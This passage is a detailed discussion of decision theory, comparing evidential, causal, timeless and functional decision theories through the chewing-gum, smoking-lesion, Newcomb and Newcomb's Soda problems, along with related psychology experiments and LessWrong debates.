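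Beside the mortality table, Yudkowsky writes that chewing gum and throat abscesses are statistically independent given the gene, and that the diagram requires this. This is mistaken, because in the table 89% of carriers who chew gum die, compared with 99% of carriers who don't. If the remark were true, gum would protect nobody and there would be no reason to chew it. The remark does hold in the smoking lesion, so it is probably another leftover from that older story. Deleting it repairs the argument. The diagram actually requires that E and X affect abscesses only through the act.

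### What Louie already knows

The repair has a more serious side effect, which is that it gives an evidential agent a reason to chew too. In Louie's world, you can infer which gene you have from the procedure you run. If Louie knows that he runs X, he knows that he is a carrier, and his act gives him no further evidence about it. An evidential agent with this knowledge would compare 89% with 99% and chew. The procedure has the same role here as the urge in the tickle defense. Under TDT, Louie should take account of the starting state of his computation, and an evidential agent can use the same information.

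Non-carriers are in the same position. A woman who notices that she judges acts by what they are evidence for can infer that she runs E and so lacks the gene. Chewing gum would lower her risk from 11% to 8%. She avoids it only because Yudkowsky stipulates that people in her world don't reason about themselves this way. If they started to, E's output would change to "chew", everyone would chew, and the correlation would disappear again.

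Louie also can't easily stay at even odds. An agent running E wouldn't ask what would happen if his computation had a different output, so by asking, Louie gets strong evidence that he runs X. His estimate of his risk rises toward 89%, but he should still chew. The case therefore separates TDT from EDT only if the evidential agent doesn't know how she decides, even while she is deciding. *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT*, a blog post, expresses a similar doubt about the older example. Its writer had cited the smoking lesion as a case that EDT gets wrong, but later thought it better to find another.

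Yudkowsky separately argues that an evidential agent still makes bad predictions. In his example, the abscesses are uncomfortable but not fatal, and an agent may develop a new one each day. A non-carrier who avoids gum expects few abscesses and gets few. Her theory also predicts many abscesses if she chews. But if someone persuaded her to try gum for a few months, she would still be a non-carrier and would get even fewer abscesses than before.

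Trying both acts in one body is a good test of what gum does, because it holds the gene fixed, but it is a weaker test of EDT. EDT predicts many abscesses for people who chew for the usual reason, which in this world is that they run X. Someone who chews because a researcher talked her into a trial knows that her reason is different, and given that evidence, EDT doesn't predict that she will fare like a carrier.

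### Functional decision theory and the smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replaced TDT in 2017 with functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose the output of her decision function that would have the best results. The theory relies on what they call subjunctive dependence. Two things subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it, as two working calculators do when they add the same numbers. Correlation alone isn't enough. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. A lesion doesn't depend on your decision function the way a predictor who models your reasoning does.

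*Functional Decision Theory* analyzes the smoking lesion in more detail than the 2010 paper analyzed the gum problem. An agent called Fiona values not dying of cancer at the equivalent of $1,000,000. The lesion causes cancer in 99% of the people who have it, while 1% of other people get cancer. It also makes people love smoking, which the model represents with two possible sets of preferences. Fiona values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. She can't tell by introspection which preferences she has.

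Each set of preferences gives a different decision function, and the lesion determines which of them controls her act. Let *p* be the probability that she has the lesion, and *q* the probability that the function for people without it outputs "smoke". When Fiona does have the lesion, she calculates as follows:

- value of smoking = *p*($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*)($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- value of refraining = *p*($10,000) + (1 − *p*)($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

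The $10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of the million, and the $990,000 is that of a 99% chance. Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000 whatever *q* is, so she smokes. This has the same form as Louie's result, in which the benefit of the act counts only when the function under consideration is the one in control.

The model improves on Louie's world in that everyone can follow FDT and the correlation still holds, because people want different things. The correct value of *q* is 0, since someone who mildly dislikes smoking won't smoke. So once Fiona had decided to smoke, she could work out that she has the lesion. That would be terrible news, but it wouldn't give her a reason to change her mind.

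The same repair doesn't work for gum, because the reason to chew doesn't depend on liking it. If CGTA only made people enjoy gum, an FDT agent without the gene would still chew to lower her risk of dying by three percentage points, unless she hated gum enough to accept the extra risk. Both functions would output "chew", and the correlation would disappear again.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that the smoking lesion becomes contrived once formalized, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. They recommend that philosophers abandon it, and offer a blackmail problem in its place. In it, you have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumor is true sends you a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that she sends it only if the rumor is false and you will pay, or the rumor is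 true and you won't. An evidential agent pays because paying is proof that there are no termites, although it doesn't affect whether there are any, but Fiona refuses. The tickle defense doesn't help the evidential agent, because she would pay even with full knowledge of her own mind.

### Where the diagram comes from

FDT and TDT both need someone to supply the diagram. In the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, objects that TDT may be assuming its answer to Newcomb's problem, because it stipulates that changing one instance of a computation changes all the others, which a two-boxer denies. He adds that the objection matters more when the computations are only roughly alike. *Functional Decision Theory* describes discovering such dependencies from observation as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. A recent essay, *Functional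 Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that FDT is too underspecified to recommend anything.

This objection has little effect on the gum problem. Mary, Norman and Louie may not be running exactly the same computation, and nobody has given a rule for deciding how similar they must be. But Louie's risk is 89% if he chews and 99% if he doesn't, whether every other carrier shares his output or none does. The advice requires only that his genes don't depend on his reasoning, which is given in the story. The objection is more serious for the claim that the evidential wish is contradictory, because that claim requires all carriers to run the same X.

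FDT revives the dispute over whether people who fare better have chosen better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT is driven by the intuition that we should judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent. Critics object that one can easily invent a world where followers of any given theory, including FDT, are punished. A reply on LessWrong argues that such worlds are unfair and that the claim that FDT wins applies only to fair ones.

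This standard is hard to apply in Louie's world. A simple count of who fares better favors E, because the people who run it lack the gene. Yudkowsky designed TDT for problems in which an agent's results depend on what she decides, not on how she decides it. In Louie's world, two people who both avoid gum face different risks, 99% for the one who runs X and 11% for the one who runs E. The gene causes that difference, not the procedure, but the two always go together. To show that X chooses well, a defender of TDT has to compare carriers with one another, as a causal theorist does.

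## Whether the gum case has the structure of Newcomb's problem

Nozick, who favored taking both boxes, challenged one-boxers to say why they choose the dominant act in cases like the gum problem but not in Newcomb's problem. He admitted that even if one-boxers can't name a difference, two-boxers still have to explain why the medical case seems clear and Newcomb's problem doesn't.

People who see no relevant difference between the two problems can consistently chew the gum and take both boxes, as causal theorists do and as Eells did with his metatickle defense. They can also consistently avoid gum and take one box, as EDT recommends to an agent who doesn't use the tickle defense. Yudkowsky chews the gum and takes one box, as do some defenders of EDT, such as Ahmed. Only people who choose this last combination have to answer Nozick. Gibbard and Harper thought there was no answer, remarking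 in passing that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon".

Nozick later suggested an answer that depends on the stakes. In 1993 he proposed that people weigh causal and evidential reasons together. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. By the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, a difference of $799,000. By the causal calculation, taking both boxes is better by only $1,000. The gum case is less lopsided. In the example population, evidential reasoning favors avoiding gum by 61.1 percentage points, and causal reasoning favors chewing it by 6.5. If a person gives weight *w* to the evidential difference and 1 − *w* to the causal one, then

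- she takes one box if 799,000*w* > 1,000(1 − *w*), so *w* must be above 0.125%
- she chews gum if 6.5(1 − *w*) > 61.1*w*, so *w* must be below about 9.6%

Anyone whose weight falls between these limits chews the gum and takes one box. On this account, the two problems could have the same structure and still call for different answers.

### Committing in advance

Yudkowsky argues that the two problems differ in structure. He imagines a causal agent who can make resolutions she cannot later break. If she expects to face Newcomb's problem, she will resolve to take one box before the predictor examines her, because the resolution causes the predictor to put the million in the box. CDT and EDT agree about this. In the gum problem, the same agent has no reason to resolve to avoid gum, because the resolution wouldn't change her genes and she would lose the gum's protection.

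A two-boxer can accept all of this. She can say that committing has different effects from choosing, because committing comes before the prediction and choosing comes after it. A commitment may have been worth making yesterday, but that is no reason to give up $1,000 today. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply, and at this point he claims only to have found a difference in structure.

The comparison is also uneven because the causal agent makes her resolution before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but nobody can make a resolution before having genes. A resolution made after the prediction would be useless in Newcomb's problem too. A fair test needs a medical case in which the agent can make her resolution before the hidden cause occurs.

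### Newcomb's Soda

Newcomb's Soda, which Yudkowsky invented, is such a case. You are about to join a double-blind trial of two sodas, in which a pseudo-random procedure assigns half of the participants to each soda. The Chocolate Soda produces a strong subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda produces one for vanilla ice cream. Because the desire is subconscious, you can't use it to work out which soda you drank, so the tickle defense doesn't help.

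After drinking, you choose one of the two ice creams. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda later receives $1,000,000, whatever they ate. Anyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda. Like chewing gum, eating vanilla brings a small benefit and very bad news.

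When the evidential agent is choosing her ice cream, she calculates:

- chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

She eats chocolate. If she could commit herself before the trial, however, her resolution would be no evidence about which soda she was going to get, and the values would be

- commit to chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- commit to vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

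She would therefore rather commit to vanilla. If she knew she would otherwise eat chocolate, she would pay up to $1,000 to bind herself.

A causal agent prefers vanilla both before and after she drinks the soda. Even beforehand, she has no reason to commit to chocolate, because committing wouldn't change which soda she gets. This answers the worry about timing, since an early commitment in Newcomb's problem does change what the predictor does.

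Yudkowsky also accuses the evidential agent of dynamic inconsistency, because she changes her preference between the two flavors even though each flavor pays her the same whenever she decides on it. The payoffs are the same if we hold her soda fixed. But people who committed to vanilla in advance would average $501,000, while those who chose it on the spot would average $101,000, because most of them would have drunk the Vanilla Soda. When Yudkowsky discusses Newcomb's problem, he compares the records of people who commit early with those of people who decide late. A defender of EDT could ask him to do the same here. This comparison would weaken the charge of inconsistency, but it wouldn't affect the difference in structure.

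A commenter on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* doesn't know how to apply decision theory to someone after a soda has corrupted their thinking. Yudkowsky finds the 90% figure believable because people are so good at rationalizing an answer they already prefer. If so, the earlier participants can't all have followed the same theory, because the correlation would then have disappeared, as it does among people who read the gum study.

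Yudkowsky put both problems, each with the 90% figure, to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box. Two of them chose vanilla immediately, and the third said chocolate but switched to vanilla after reconsidering. One of the three one-boxers felt that his answers were inconsistent but kept them.

Nozick's weights can't explain these answers. The stakes in the two problems are the same, so any weight that favors one box also favors chocolate. But this is an anecdote about four people who knew the questioner, and he had already written down the answers he thought many people would find most appealing.

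### How people choose in experiments

Psychologists have tested larger groups on whether people choose acts for what those acts indicate. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some of the students that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told the others that such people tolerate it worse. Holding an arm in water doesn't lengthen anyone's life, but the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told indicated a long life. The average time rose by about 12 seconds in the first group and fell by about 8 in the second. A wish to look healthy in front of the experimenters might explain both changes, while a wish to seem tough might explain only the rise.

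In a second experiment, 315 undergraduates each read one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Under one theory, a student could imagine that her own vote would induce like-minded people to vote. More students said they would vote after reading that theory, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both.

People who act this way may not endorse the reasoning. In an experiment in *Effort denial in self-deception*, women held an arm in painful water. They changed their pain tolerance when this was a good sign for the future quality of their skin, but judged their own effort in a way that implied the opposite. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) suggests that people can do this only when a situation is vague enough for them to see a deliberate act as something they merely observe. If a woman knows that she is keeping her arm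 in the water to get good news, that intention explains her tolerance, which is then no longer evidence about her skin. The gum problem leaves little room for such vagueness, since the agent knows that she is making a choice.

People seem to reason causally when a scenario spells out the causes. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure of a scenario, not the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices much like interventions, which set something from outside and so give no information about its usual causes. A person who thinks about gum this way will chew it.

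Such a person might still take one box. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal describes a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 participants that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. They also said that 92% of the people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. The program didn't exist. Only about a dollar was at stake, so the participants had little reason to think hard. The experiment also didn't test what the same people would have done about gum.

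### A predictor that reads a gene

Caspar Oesterheld challenged LessWrong readers with a case that combines the two problems. A study shows that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene, and that one-boxers don't. A predictor called Omega offers you the usual boxes. It has only looked at your DNA, without simulating you or studying your reasoning, and it put the million in the opaque box if you lack the gene.

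In this genetic Newcomb problem, taking the extra box corresponds to chewing gum, the gene to CGTA, and the missing million to the abscess. Oesterheld presumed that most of his readers would take one box, and asked how this case differed from the gum problem. He suspected that people who chew the gum assume, without saying so, that CGTA works through a craving that someone who knows about the study could easily override.

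This case belongs with the gum case under Yudkowsky's precommitment test. A causal agent has her genes long before she can make any resolution, so she has no reason to commit to taking one box, even if she can do so before Omega looks at her DNA. In the original problem, committing before Omega examines her would be early enough. Anyone who relies on the test to defend both chewing gum and taking one box in Newcomb's problem should therefore take both boxes here.

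Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, a relative of TDT, replied that the answer depends on how Omega chose the gene. If Omega picked a gene at random, and it happens to correlate with taking both boxes, then the choices of people who reason as you do have no effect on who gets the million, and taking both boxes adds $1,000. But if Omega searched for the gene that best predicts taking both boxes, those choices could affect which gene it found, and therefore who gets the million. Dai saw no corresponding search in the gum problem.

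Oesterheld wasn't persuaded. He answered that if Omega usually looks at some unrelated gene, the two-boxing gene has almost no influence on the money, and the case may no longer resemble Newcomb's problem. The body always copies CGTA and the abscesses follow, just as Omega in his version always reads the two-boxing gene and fills the box accordingly.

That is a fair objection to using a random gene, but it doesn't answer Dai's question about how the gene and the reward came to be correlated. In Yudkowsky's gum story, evolution selected for chewing among people with CGTA, but it didn't assign CGTA to people according to whether they would chew. Oesterheld doesn't say how Omega chose its gene or whether the people in the study reasoned as you do, and Dai's answer depends on these facts.

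Other commenters held that the genetic version is the same as the original problem. One of them, who would take one box and would also refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, imagined playing the role of Omega against deterministic computer programs. Omega reads each program's code and pays the ones that will take one box. If a program takes both boxes on the grounds that its code is already written, Omega will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. On this view, a gene that determines your choice is like the program's code.

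A commenter on the other side proposed a case in which some people carry a gene that makes them sneeze in bright light. Omega gives $1,000,000 to anyone with the gene, then shines a light at you and gives you $1,000 if you don't sneeze. Sneezing would be good news because it suggests you have the gene, but you should still hold it in if you can.

The two commenters are describing different genes. If a gene determines all of your reasoning about the boxes, Omega learns how you reason by reading the gene. If the gene only makes one choice more common, you can reason your way to either choice without changing what Omega has seen. Another commenter would take both boxes if the correlation were around 70%, but might take only one if it were 99.9%, because that would suggest genes are much more closely tied to how people think than he had believed.

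### Statistics and simulation

Neal's answer to Newcomb's problem also depends on what the predictor has learned about you. A predictor could sort people by traits such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then use data on how each group tends to choose. Its predictions wouldn't have to be very accurate, since EDT favors taking one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. Neal recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics like these.

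The argument begins with a version of the smoking lesion that resembles Louie's world. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the same facts, including that a randomized trial found no effect of smoking on cancer. Smokers outside the trial still get more cancer, so the lesion must affect how people decide. Eells had ruled this out for rational people, but Neal answers that careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be using a wrong rule.

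In this version, the agent has no urge to notice, and EDT seems to advise against smoking. Neal compares the case to discovering that people who decide rationally get cancer more often, where it would be odd to try to avoid cancer by deciding irrationally. Neal grants that a defender of EDT might not share this intuition.

Neal then imagines a test for the lesion and suggests that an evidential agent would pay for it, then smoke regardless of the result. On the gum figures, however, an evidential agent should refuse even a free test, provided that taking it is no evidence about her genes. This is at least as strange as paying for one. Without a test, she avoids gum and puts her risk at 19.8%. If she took the test, she would chew gum regardless of the result, so before seeing it she would put her risk at 48.5%.

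The next step is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone and fills every opaque box if most people are one-boxers. Suppose you know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and you consider these equally likely. If you think you are typical, taking one box is evidence that most people do the same and raises the probability of the million to 80%. EDT then values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. But in any such group, everyone gets the million or nobody does, so the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

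Neal thinks the same causal reasoning applies when a statistical predictor makes a separate prediction for each person. A one-boxer can reject this step, because in that case the people who take one box end up richer on average.

Near-perfect prediction is different, in Neal's view, because it would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, you can't tell while deliberating whether you are the real person or the simulation. In Yudkowsky's story about Andy, the causal agent takes for granted that he isn't the copy. Neal's causal agent gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real person to get the money. If she is the real person, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. The expected gain from taking one box is

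0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

So CDT recommends taking one box, even without a timeless diagram. This result depends on the simulated person caring about the real one. An agent who would stop caring about the real person if she turned out to be the simulation would still take both boxes under CDT.

The gum problem involves no such simulation. Someone who accepts Neal's argument can therefore chew the gum, take one box from a simulating predictor, and tell Nozick that her choice may cause the box to be filled. She can't say this about a statistical predictor. Yudkowsky told his friends only that the predictor was right 90% of the time. Neal thinks only a much more accurate predictor would need a simulation, so he would presumably have advised them to take both boxes.
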